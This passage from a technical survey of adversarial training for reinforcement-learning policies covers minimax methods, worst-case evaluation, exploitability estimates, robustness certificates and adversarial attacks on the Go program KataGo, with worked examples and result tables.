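The second algorithm of Liu and colleagues replaces the full best response with a single gradient step each for the attacker and the policy. The attacker takes much larger steps, so it stays close to a best response while the policy changes slowly. Monette and colleagues use the same difference in speed for an adversary that chooses levels.

The proof sets the policy's step size in proportion to ε⁸ and the attacker's in proportion to ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the policy's steps are 10,000 times smaller than the attacker's. The lemma behind the theorem bounds the number of updates by a quantity proportional to 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the tolerance ε multiplies the bound by 1,024. Each update takes much less computation than a complete best response, but the theory is little help in choosing a practical ratio of step sizes.

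Liu and colleagues got better results in Kuhn poker and RoboSumo when they solved the adversary's problem more fully. Kuhn poker is small enough that they could calculate the exact best response by searching the game tree. Training with it converged fastest, had the lowest exploitability and varied least between runs. The two-speed algorithm came close when the attacker was fast enough, and training both sides at the same speed did worse. In RoboSumo, a wrestling game between simulated robots, no exact best response is available. The two-speed policy's score settled quickly, while the same-speed policy's kept oscillating. New attackers trained against the finished policies did worst against the two-speed policy.

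### Alternating blocks of training

In another common arrangement, the adversary trains for a block of episodes while the policy stays fixed, then the policy trains while the adversary stays fixed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* introduced this for observation errors under the name ATLA. If each side trains until it reaches a best response, the method becomes the alternating best-response scheme that cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Shorter blocks may avoid the cycle, but then neither side fully learns its best response to the other.

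*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) points out that alternation roughly doubles the number of environment steps. In its comparison, PPO used 5 million steps on three simulated robots and 10 million on a fourth, and ATLA used twice as many on each. Alternation also fits poorly with *off-policy* methods, which save data by reusing old episodes. The policy is part of the adversary's environment, so an old episode shows how an outdated policy reacted.

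Their own method, VALT, derives the adversary from the policy's value estimates. Policy and adversary have opposite interests, so the adversary's value function is the policy's with the sign reversed, and there is no need to learn a second one. Let V(s, x) be the expected value of being in true state s and acting on the false reading x. The adversary shows reading x with a probability proportional to

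p(x) × exp(−V(s, x)/τ),

where p is a fixed distribution over permitted readings. As τ falls, the adversary concentrates on the worst reading. A second version shows the worst reading found by a gradient search with a fixed probability, and otherwise a random one.

The weighting limits the shortfall of the first version much as the entropy term did for Monette and colleagues' adversary. If p gives equal weight to N permitted readings in each state, the limit of τ log N now applies at every step, so the return is within τ log N / (1 − γ) of the worst case. With 100 readings, τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the gap is at most 4.6, compared with a highest return of 100. This calculation is not in the paper. It assumes exact values and leaves out the policy's bonus for acting randomly.

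Nakanishi and colleagues prove that the value estimates for a fixed policy converge, because each round of updating shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. They also prove that a policy update improves the policy against a fixed adversary. Neither result proves that alternating these two steps converges, because the adversary changes after each policy update. Players in rock-paper-scissors can cycle for the same reason, even though each move is an improvement against the opponent's last one.

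They tested the methods with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. Each cell gives the return without an attack and then the lowest return under any of their attacks, for the median run:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without an adversary | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SAC with a penalty on changes in output | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
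| Alternating blocks | 7,487 / 1,823 | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 6,351 / −354 |
| VALT, weighted readings | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |
| VALT, worst reading with fixed probability | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |

Alternation needed 5.5 to 13 million steps and VALT needed 0.5 to 3 million, yet both versions of VALT were more robust in every task except Hopper, where the three methods were similarly robust. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that alternation fails because the two learners are hard to keep in balance. However, most of these methods also include the penalty in some tasks, and in Walker2d the penalty alone did better than either version of VALT.

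A full-strength attack could also prevent a policy from learning. On the Ant task, the first version of VALT became too pessimistic to learn when trained only on attacked observations, so Nakanishi and colleagues collected half the data without attacks.

### A finite set of adversaries

A designer can also keep several adversaries and use whichever does the most damage to the current policy. In rock-paper-scissors, three adversaries solve the inner problem exactly if one always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, because at least one of these moves is always a best response.

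When adversaries vary continuously, a finite set may not include the worst one. Suppose an adversary has d settings between 0 and 1, and changing every setting by at most r changes the return by at most r. To guarantee an adversary within 0.05 of the worst case, a grid needs about 10 values for each setting, or 100 adversaries for two settings and 10 billion for ten. Random sampling needs far fewer if good attacks are common. If one adversary in ten is within 0.05 of the worst case, 44 random ones include at least one of these with 99% probability. But how common good attacks are may differ for each policy, so a set that covers the initial policy well may miss the weaknesses of the final one.

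*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* trains a policy against a group of adversaries and proves that the group can approximate the inner problem. It then replaces the worst return with the average over the k worst adversaries, so that a single unlikely adversary has less influence. For example, if the policy gets 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 against four adversaries, the worst return is 0.2 and the average of the two worst is 0.35. The policy can still learn from the average if one adversary is unbeatable. But the average is also 0.15 further above the true worst-case return, which is reasonable only if the worst adversary is unrealistic.

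### A linear system where the shortfall can be calculated

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, study RARL in linear-quadratic systems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state, the action and the disturbance, and costs are quadratic. They find that if the initial policy cannot withstand the adversary, RARL can learn a policy that makes the system unstable. They prove that a double-loop method, which solves the adversary's problem in an inner loop, converges to the global optimum when it starts from a policy that can withstand the adversary.

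A one-dimensional system makes both results concrete. (The system and its figures are a separate calculation.) The next position is the current position x plus the action plus the disturbance. The policy's action is −kx and the adversary's disturbance is lx, so training adjusts only k and l. Each step costs

x² + action² − 5 × disturbance²,

where the last term charges the adversary for its effort. The policy minimises the total cost from x = 1 and the adversary maximises it. Suppose the adversary reaches only a fixed fraction of its best l each time, and the policy adapts fully to it. Training then settles as follows:

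| Fraction of the adversary's best response | Policy's gain k | Worst-case cost | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 1.788 | 0.063 |
| Half | 0.683 | 1.733 | 0.008 |
| All | 0.725 | 1.725 | 0 |

A half-complete response removes most of the loss, and completing it gains little more. Here, an incomplete inner solution is a cheap approximation.

This is true only if the policy is robust enough to begin with. Without a disturbance, any k between 0 and 2 brings x back towards 0, but if k is below 0.5, the adversary can raise the total cost without limit. At k = 0.4, for example, a disturbance with l = 0.4 holds x at 1, and every step adds 0.36 to the total. If a gradient step overshoots to l = 0.5, x grows by 10% per step, but the adversary's charge now exceeds the other costs, so the total heads towards minus infinity. Since the policy is trained to minimise this total,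 training does not push it to stabilise the system. Solving the inner problem more fully does not help, because the problem has no finite solution at k = 0.4.

### Same best policy, different stopping points

When the adversary corrupts observations, solving its problem more exactly can make training worse, even though the best policy is unchanged. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compare *ordinary* policy optimisation, which maximises return without an attack, with *worst-case* optimisation, which maximises return under the strongest attack. They keep the restriction that the best action is the same for the false reading as for the true state, so the ordinary optimum is also the robust optimum. But gradient training reaches only stationary points, and the two methods stop at very different ones.

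They used PPO on four simulated robots, trained 17 agents per method and reported the median. The next table gives returns without an attack and the lowest return under six attacks:

| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Worst-case, no attack | Ordinary, lowest under attack | Worst-case, lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
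| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

In HalfCheetah, worst-case training reduced the ordinary return by 72%. The resulting policy lost less than a quarter of its return under attack, but that return was already low. If both methods had found the shared optimum, all four returns in each row would have been equally high.

### The error that more training does not remove

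The convergence theorem of Li and colleagues concerns the gradient of the worst-case return, written g_k at update k. After K updates,

average of E‖g_k‖² ≤ 4σ √(ΔL/K) + 2M²ζ/μ.

Here σ² bounds the noise in the sampled gradient, Δ is the gap between the initial policy's worst-case return and the best possible worst-case return, and L bounds how quickly the gradient changes with the policy. M bounds how quickly the policy's gradient changes with the false reading, and μ measures the curvature of the adversary's problem. The adversary's tolerance, ζ, is an upper bound on how much any other permitted reading would lower its objective, as estimated from the current gradient. (The paper uses δ for this, but δ has a different meaning in the equilibrium definition above.)

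The first term halves when the number of updates, K, quadruples, but the second does not depend on K. If the adversary's problem is strongly curved, a reading with tolerance ζ lies within √(ζ/μ) of the worst reading, so the policy's gradient is wrong by at most M√(ζ/μ), an error that can recur at each update. With M = 1, μ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.01, for example, the second term is 0.04, so the theorem allows a typical gradient length of 0.2 however long training lasts, unless the adversary's problem is solved more accurately.

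Even with ζ = 0, the theorem promises only a small gradient, not a high return.

The theorem's assumption about curvature is also doubtful. The proof requires the sampled return times the logarithm of the action's probability to be strongly convex in the false reading, which means that it curves upward in every direction. For a normally distributed action whose mean is linear in the reading, the logarithm curves downward, so the product does too whenever the return is positive. HalfCheetah has 17-dimensional observations and 6-dimensional actions, so a linear policy has at least 11 directions in which the reading can change without affecting the mean action, and the product is flat along them. The proof also treats one reading as the worst for every sampled action. This is generally impossible with two actions that both have positive returns, because a reading that makes one less likely makes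 the other more likely. The theorem is therefore more useful as an explanation of how adversary error enters training than as a guarantee for these experiments.

### A trap in two rooms

Li and colleagues illustrate the poor stopping points with a two-state, two-action environment. The worst-case stationary policy there gets less than half the return of the ordinary one, with both returns measured from the lowest possible return. Worst-case training reaches a poor stationary point from about a third of initial policies.

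A different two-state example, constructed to have the same features, shows how such a point arises. A mouse starts in room 1 in 90% of episodes, and rewards are not discounted. In room 1, going left earns a crumb worth 0.5 and ends the episode, while going right leads to room 2. In room 2, going right earns cheese worth 1 and going left earns nothing. The adversary can make either room look like the other. Going right is best in both rooms, so a false reading never changes the best action.

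Let p be the probability that the mouse goes right when it sees room 1, and q the probability that it goes right when it sees room 2. Without an attack, its return is

0.9 × [0.5(1 − p) + pq] + 0.1q.

Raising q always increases this return, and once q is above 0.5, raising p does too. Ordinary gradient training therefore always ends with a mouse that goes right in both rooms and earns 1. Under attack, the returns are different:

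| Policy | Return without an attack | Return under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always left (p = q = 0) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| p = 0, q = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.405 |
| p = q = 0.1 | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| p = q = 0.19 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| Always right (p = q = 1) | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows why worst-case training can get stuck at always going left. When the mouse starts to go right in room 2, the adversary disguises room 2 as room 1, so the mouse still misses the cheese. The adversary also disguises room 1 as room 2, which sometimes makes the mouse leave the crumb behind. The change therefore lowers the worst-case return, as does every other small change from always going left. With very small gradient steps, training gets stuck this way whenever p + q starts below about 0.39, which is true of about 8% of initial policies.

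The always-left mouse is perfectly robust because it ignores its observations, but it is bad at its task. The HalfCheetah policy in the earlier table looks similar, with so little return that it has little to lose from an attack.

Li and colleagues say the cause is that the strongest adversary reshapes the objective. It barely lowers the return of robust policies but greatly lowers that of fragile ones, which creates valleys between good policies. They prove that removing a single policy can split the set of robust policies in two. The two rooms have a similarly narrow connection. Once q exceeds 0.5, an attack is harmless only if p = q, so the robust policies form a single line that leads to the best one. A narrow connection traps training only if the worst-case return also falls along every route out, as it does here. Otherwise, gradient steps can pass through fragile policies.

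This also explains why a complete best response is safe in the theorem of Liu and colleagues, where the policy observes the true state. They prove that, under the mismatch condition, a policy that no small change can improve is nearly optimal. This no longer holds when one reading determines the mouse's behaviour in both rooms.

### Substituting the most disruptive reading

Li and colleagues respond by changing the adversary's objective. Their *bilevel* method, BARPO, maximises return under an adversary that, in every state, chooses the permitted reading at which the policy's action probabilities differ most from those at the true state, measured by KL divergence. A noisy gradient search finds the reading, and the policy then takes a gradient step as if the reading were fixed. SA-Reg searches for a similar reading but adds the divergence to the loss as a penalty, whereas BARPO uses the reading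 to generate behaviour and trains on the resulting return.

In the two rooms, this adversary swaps the rooms whenever p and q differ, whether or not the swap does any harm. The return under attack becomes

0.9 × [0.5(1 − q) + pq] + 0.1p,

which is the ordinary return with p and q exchanged. It has no trap, and gradient training reaches the mouse that always goes right. For that mouse, a swap changes nothing, so the final policy is also optimal under the strongest attack.

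The adversary that achieves this is a poor approximation to the worst case. For example, a mouse that goes right in room 1 and left in room 2 misses both the crumb and the cheese and earns 0. When the adversary swaps the rooms, the mouse takes the crumb in room 1 and the cheese in room 2, which raises its return to 0.55. The adversary's tolerance η is therefore at least 0.55. The final policy is still safe, because the adversary's shortfall against it is 0.

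Li and colleagues support the substitution with a theorem about an adversary that lowers return by gradient descent. When the resulting divergence is small, the damage is at least proportional to the divergence, up to a smaller correction. But the theorem covers only readings chosen to do damage, so it does not show that a reading chosen for its divergence does any. In the two rooms, such a reading may raise the return.

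They also state that every version of the bilevel method preserves the optimal robust policy, which follows from their restriction on readings. However, a weaker adversary can make other policies optimal too. For example, with no adversary, a policy that acts perfectly on true observations is optimal even if it fails on every false one.

### Results with and without guidance

The full method adds a second ingredient, *guidance*, which mixes the ordinary objective into training with a fixed weight. Li and colleagues also tested each adversary without it. Each cell shows the return without an attack and then the lowest return under the six attacks. Figures marked "about" follow from percentages in the text:

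| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, no guidance | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Worst-case, with guidance | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / about 1,090 | about 5,390 / 1,185 |
| Bilevel, no guidance | about 3,680 / 1,040 | about 4,270 / 3,470 | about 3,610 / 3,330 | about 3,640 / 2,650 |
| Bilevel, with guidance | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

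Changing only the adversary raised both the return without an attack and the lowest return under attack in all four tasks. In HalfCheetah, the first rose by 156% and the second by 209%. The smallest improvement was in Hopper, where the lowest return under attack rose by 4%.

Guidance alone restored the ordinary return in every task, raising it from 1,412 to 4,997 in HalfCheetah. But it barely changed the lowest return under attack in HalfCheetah and reduced it in Ant, so most of the gain in robustness in those two tasks came from the change of adversary. In Walker2d, guidance alone nearly doubled the lowest return under attack. Adding guidance to the bilevel method lowered robustness in Walker2d and HalfCheetah and raised it in the other two tasks.

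Li and colleagues conclude that worst-case training with guidance still gets stuck at stationary points with low returns. The table supports this only for returns under attack, since the guided method slightly outperformed the full bilevel method in three tasks without an attack. In every task, the full method's lowest return under attack was higher than those of SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL, beating the best of the three by between 4% (Hopper) and 154% (Walker2d).

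### Why a less exact adversary may help

The theorem's second term seems to be a reason to use a more accurate adversary, but a less accurate one did better in the experiments. Both can hold because a small worst-case gradient is an advantage only at a good stationary point. In the two rooms, the mouse keeps going left against a perfect adversary, and an error in the adversary can change that. The same kind of error could prevent another policy from settling at a good point, and the theorem does not determine which will happen.

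The experiments do not prove that poor stationary points caused the low returns. An adversary that minimises return has to make noisy estimates of long-term returns from sampled episodes. An adversary that maximises divergence needs only the policy network, so it may produce better training data because its problem is easier to solve, even if worst-case training does not get stuck at poor stationary points. The "strongest" adversary in these experiments is also an approximation, so the low returns could come from solving the inner problem poorly instead of too exactly.

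To separate the explanations, one could take a policy trained with the bilevel method and continue training it against the return-minimising adversary. In the two rooms, the always-right mouse would keep its policy. If a robot's returns also stayed high, the difficulty would be in reaching good policies. If they collapsed, either the noisy adversary would be the more likely cause or the policy had weaknesses that the six attacks missed.

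A policy's lowest score under the six attacks is only an upper bound on its true worst-case return, which may be far lower. In HalfCheetah, the full method scored 4,837 without an attack and 4,729 under an attack that selects readings by almost the same divergence as the bilevel adversary, but it scored 3,181 against an attacker trained to push the policy's actions in harmful directions. Some attacks seemed to help. In Hopper, the worst-case policy scored 2,101 without an attack and 3,156 under one of the six. The improvement from the bilevel adversary is large enough in three of the four tasks to be worth testing elsewhere, but these scores do not show how close the policies came to the shared optimum.

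## Measuring how far a trained policy is from the minimax optimum

A trained policy's worst-case return is usually unknown, but a designer can bound it from above and below. The return under any permitted attack is an upper bound, because the worst attack lowers the return at least as much. A *certificate* gives a lower bound by proving that no permitted adversary can push the return below a stated value.

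### From limits on return to limits on distance

Let U be the policy's lowest return under any attack tried so far, and L the certified lower bound on its return. The true worst-case return lies between L and U. For example, if U is 0.6 and L is 0.2, the worst-case return could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. This range narrows when a better attack lowers U or a better proof raises L.

The distance from the minimax optimum also depends on the best worst-case return that any policy can achieve. This value is at most the best return without an attack and at least the certified return of any policy. Suppose these bounds are 1 and 0.7, and the policy being measured has a certified return of 0.2 and a return of 0.6 under attack. That policy is then at least 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 below the optimum. A damaging attack alone does not prove that a better policy exists, because every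 policy might suffer the same damage.

For regret, the upper and lower limits swap. If the mouse has a regret of 0.3 in one maze, its worst-case regret is at least 0.3. If the policy sees the level, the optimum has zero regret, so the policy is also at least 0.3 from the optimum.

### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, the best worst-case return is the *value* of the game. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) measure each player's policy by how far its return against a best response falls below that value. Adding the two players' shortfalls gives *NashConv*, and dividing that sum by the number of players gives *exploitability*. Liu and colleagues leave the value of the game out of their measure, which shifts every policy's score by the same amount.

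Calculating NashConv doesn't require knowing the game's value. The two players' values add up to 0, so NashConv equals what a best response wins against the first policy plus what a best response wins against the second. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the initial policy loses 0.3 per round to its best response. If both players use it, NashConv is 0.6 and exploitability is 0.3.

In a large game, an exact best response is out of reach, but one can estimate it:

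1. Freeze the policy, which turns it into a fixed part of the environment.
2. Train a fresh adversary against it with ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. Play new games between the two and average the adversary's winnings.

The trained adversary cannot win more on average than a best response would, so the estimate is a lower limit on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues checked how close it comes in games where the exact figure is available. In two-player Texas hold'em with simplified betting, they also compared it with an older method, which searches a short way ahead using a rule of thumb about poker:

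| Game | Frozen policy | Exact NashConv | Trained adversary | Poker-specific search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, a small poker game | Random play | 4.74 | 4.07 | not tested |
| Leduc | A trained network | 4.78 | 4.46 | not tested |
| Texas hold'em | Random play | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |
| Texas hold'em | Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |

Each method missed about a third of the exploitability in one of the hold'em tests and almost none in the other. The poker search did well against the policy that always calls because its heuristic assumes the opponent will always call. Both results are lower bounds on exploitability, so an evaluator can run both methods and keep the higher figure, which was within about 1% of the exact value in each hold'em test.

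Playing a policy against a strong opponent is a poor substitute for training an adversary against it. A nearly optimal Leduc poker player won 0.72 per game from the trained network, only about 30% of what a best response would have won. This is because equilibrium play protects against losses but isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

The fresh adversary can also fail to learn. In chess, it beat an early version of a program trained by self-play but none of the later ones. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. The program was still far from perfect, since it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker had a realistic chance of finding a weakness.

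### Six attacks on one ordinary policy

Li and colleagues give a clear example of how much the result depends on the evaluator. They attacked their ordinary PPO policy for HalfCheetah in six ways. Every attack could change the observations by the same amount:

| How the evaluator chooses false readings | Return | Loss compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5,048 | – |
| Random noise | 4,463 | 12% |
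| Using the policy's own value estimates | 3,281 | 35% |
| Using a value function trained for the attack | 1,049 | 79% |
| Maximising the change in the policy's actions | 918 | 82% |
| Training an attacker to pick harmful actions to aim for | −69 | 101% |
| Training an attacker to pick the readings | −213 | 104% |

The policy is the same in every row, so the differences come from how well the evaluator solves the inner problem. An evaluator who tested only random noise would call this policy robust. The attack with a trained value function fell short of the worst case, since it did slightly less damage than an attack that maximises the change in actions and ignores long-term consequences.

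The strongest attack varied by environment. The attacker that picks readings did the most damage in HalfCheetah and Hopper, while the one that picks harmful actions did more in Walker2d and Ant. In Ant, the ordinary policy scored −1,398 against the attacker that picks readings and −3,107 against the one that picks harmful actions. The lowest of the six scores is therefore a better estimate of the worst case than the score under any one attack fixed in advance.

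### Searching for better attackers

Attackers may miss a weakness because they explore too little, as in the chess example. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) reward attackers for exploration as well as for damage in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*. They tried four kinds of exploration, such as reaching unfamiliar states or behaving differently from earlier attackers. The resulting attackers reduced the performance of policies trained with WocaR by 34% to 54% across four tasks. One of these policies controlled a walking robot and had learned to lower its body. An earlier type of learned attacker could neither topple the robot nor slow it down, but the new attacker made it fall.

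The new attackers had less information than the earlier type. They learned only from whether the policy succeeded at its task, while the earlier type used the rewards from the policy's own training. Some defences held against attackers that explored in one way but failed against attackers that explored in another, so success against one attacker is weak evidence of success against others. In a two-player game where one simulated humanoid tries to run past another, an attacker trained this way won about 84% of the time. It learned to intercept the runner, whereas the earlier attacker collapsed on the ground and failed to block it.

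The settings used to train an attacker matter too. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences. The most damaging 5% of combinations overlapped little between defences. An evaluator who tunes an attacker on one policy and reuses its settings on another may therefore overestimate the second policy's robustness.

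Their full evaluation, like their tests of constrained penalties, used 2,328 attackers per policy, compared with roughly 30 to 200 in most earlier work. If only 1% of settings expose a weakness, 30 random choices have about a 26% chance of including at least one of them. In a separate test, Andam and colleagues compared a complete grid of settings with random samples of up to 56. The larger samples came closer to matching the grid's strongest attacks, but none found a stronger one. Testing six methods with the full evaluation took about 8,300 processor-hours per environment, excluding the search for good training settings.

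Averages over such a population can mislead. Among five policies that faced the same 432 attackers, the policy with the highest mean and median scores scored almost nothing against some attackers. Andam and colleagues recommend using the minimum, or the average over a chosen share of the worst attackers. The choice of share can change the ranking. In Walker2d, their own method beat SA-Reg when they averaged over at most the worst 2% of attackers, but SA-Reg did better when they averaged over a larger share.

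The minimum also tends to be too low, because it partly selects for bad luck. Suppose 2,328 attackers are equally strong and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 500. With 10 episodes per attacker, the lowest average would be about 550 below the true return. With 1,000 episodes, the number that Andam and colleagues used, it would be about 55 below. Rerunning the apparently strongest attacker on new episodes removes this bias.

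### Estimating worst-case return from ordinary episodes

The method that Andam and colleagues propose, *Advis*, estimates the return under attack without running an attack. It reuses episodes from ordinary training:

1. Compute a range for the policy's output over all permitted readings, as the penalties based on convex relaxation do.
2. For each action in an episode, use this range to find RADIAL's worst-case probability, which is low for good actions and high for bad ones.
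3. Divide this by the probability with which the policy actually chose the action, and multiply these ratios over the episode.
4. Average the returns of the episodes, weighted by these products.

*Importance sampling* uses episodes collected with one policy to estimate how another would perform. Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese after 10 good actions, each with an ordinary probability of 0.9 and a worst-case probability of 0.8. The episode's weight is the product of the 10 probability ratios, (0.8/0.9)^10, or about 0.31. This product accounts for errors that build up over many steps, whereas RADIAL treats each action separately.

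The product also makes the estimate unstable. After 100 such actions, the weight is about 0.000008, so a few unusual episodes can dominate the average. Advis therefore works on short sections of episodes, uses lower-variance versions of the estimate, and gradually increases the permitted error during training.

Even with unlimited data, the estimate can be too low or too high, so it is not a certificate. For example, a policy might choose among three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a false reading might change each probability by up to 0.1. If only the first action is good, the worst-case probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. These sum to 1.1, so no single reading can produce them. (This example follows from the definition and is not in the paper.) The method also judges actions by their value without an attack, so it may miss actions that are harmful only when later observations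 are false. The estimate is useful for training, but the finished policy needs a separate test.

Andam and colleagues trained each method for 2 million steps and ran the full set of attackers against the results. They also tested two methods that train in alternating blocks. Each cell shows the return without an attack and then the lowest return under attack:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
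|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| Alternating, adversary picks readings | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| Alternating, adversary picks harmful actions | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |

Advis's lowest return was also higher than those of SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR on their own, though only 2% higher than RADIAL's in HalfCheetah. With batches of a similar size, Advis took about 1.4 times as long to train as ordinary PPO, compared with about 1.9 times for SA-Reg and 2.1 times for WocaR. Without an attack, Advis's return was lower than SA-Reg's in all three tasks.

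The comparison leaves out combinations of methods. In the tests of constrained penalties, the lowest return of RADIAL combined with SA-Reg was higher than that of Advis in HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The two sets of results appear comparable, because the scores for the separate methods are identical in both. Hopper was the only environment where Advis did better than every other method in both sets.

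The evaluation also shows why testing against one family of attackers is not enough. In Walker2d, the third policy in the table scored 4,701 against attackers that pick readings, but only 1,624 against those that use a trained value function. The ordinary HalfCheetah policy that Li and colleagues tested scored lower against the attackers that pick readings.

### Certificates for the return

Certificates give lower bounds on worst-case performance. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) obtains them by *smoothing*, which means adding random noise to observations and averaging over it. A small false reading shifts the noisy observations only slightly, so it can change the average only by a limited amount. For example, in a single decision, the average values of the best and second-best actions might be 0.8 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. In that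 case, no false reading within about 0.042 of the true observation changes the chosen action.

To certify the return of a whole episode, one can run the policy many times with noise but no attack. Let ε be the largest permitted error at each step, σ the standard deviation of the noise and H the number of steps. (This ε measures observation error, not the policy's tolerance.) The median return under attack is then at least the return at the percentile

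Φ(−ε√H / σ)

of the unattacked runs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and H = 100, this is the 16th percentile. If 84% of the noisy runs return at least 0.7, the median under any permitted attack is also at least 0.7. With 400 steps, the relevant percentile drops to about the 2nd, so longer episodes quickly weaken the guarantee. More noise strengthens it but may make the policy worse.

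A similar bound on the average return is much looser. With the same figures and returns between 0 and 1, it subtracts 0.8 from the average return under noise, so even a perfect policy gets a certificate of only 0.2.

Wu and colleagues also give a bound for deterministic environments that needs no percentile. At each step, their method finds every action that a permitted reading could trigger, follows all of them, and takes the lowest return on any resulting path. The number of paths can grow very quickly, which limits the method to small errors or short episodes.

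All these guarantees apply to the smoothed policy, so the designer must deploy that version. They also depend on sampling, which leaves a small chance of error, and some rely on an estimated range for the network's values.

Wu and colleagues compared their certificates with returns under a gradient-based attack. In the Atari game Freeway, the certified and attacked returns of some policies were equal over a wide range of error sizes, so the worst-case return is known exactly in those cases. In Pong, the search over paths gave useful certificates only for very small errors. Some policies had the same return under attack but very different certificates. A policy with a lower certificate may have a weakness that the attack missed, or it may be harder to prove robust.

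### Training against known opponents in Go

Go is a good test of whether adversarial training protects against new adversaries, because the strongest programs play far better than humans. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo is an open-source program that learns by playing itself and combines a neural network with search. They measure the amount of search in *visits* per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

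Earlier work had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although the adversary itself loses to amateurs. It exploits the program's misjudgement of large ring-shaped groups of stones, which humans easily learn to handle. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions of this kind to a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a per cent.
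- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and a defender for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
- They also trained a new program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, to see whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness.

The first two defences worked against the adversaries used in training. KataGo with the added positions never lost to the original adversary, and each defender in the nine rounds soon won over 95% of its games against the adversary it trained on, at 256 visits. The transformer program, which had no adversarial training, lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary at 512 visits. Adversaries trained against the finished programs did much better:

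| Finished program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same program, another adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| The same defender, another adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games needed only 6% as much computation as the program it beat, and it found a weakness unrelated to ring-shaped groups. The adversary that won 81% needed less than 5% as much computation. Although it had never played the intermediate defenders, it found a variation on the ring-shaped groups. Humans find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the defenders did not generalise from one to the next. The nine adversaries used in training therefore fell far short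 of covering the worst case.

If the players alternate colours and draws are impossible, an optimal player wins at least half its games on average against any opponent. A program that wins 19% of its games is therefore at least 31 percentage points below the optimum. The adversary's 42% win rate alone does not show that the defender falls short of the optimum, but the same adversary won 90% of its games when the defender searched less.

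The nine rounds also show how a weak attacker can make a policy look robust. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against their own defenders. The final adversary beat all of those defenders, even when they used a lot of search, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. Similarly, the adversary that beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The other adversary still won 42% at 65,536 visits, so testing with the first adversary alone could have wrongly suggested that more search solves the problem.

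The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, especially against programs that search more. Exploitability does not measure how hard a winning attack is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a chess player who loses only to one ingenious line is as exploitable as one who always resigns. Tseng and colleagues therefore also ask how much computation it takes to train a winning adversary, whether extra search protects the program, and whether the program makes mistakes that humans would avoid.

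The results do not rule out that adversarial training could work with many more opponents. Defending against a fixed adversary took little computation, but finding new adversaries took about 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways to find varied attacks, or training methods that maintain a population of strategies, might eventually cover enough of the weaknesses.

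### A procedure for judging a robustness claim

1. **State the adversary set.** Specify what the adversary can change, by how much, how often and with what knowledge of the policy. A return of 4,000 under small observation errors says nothing about larger ones, or about changes in friction.
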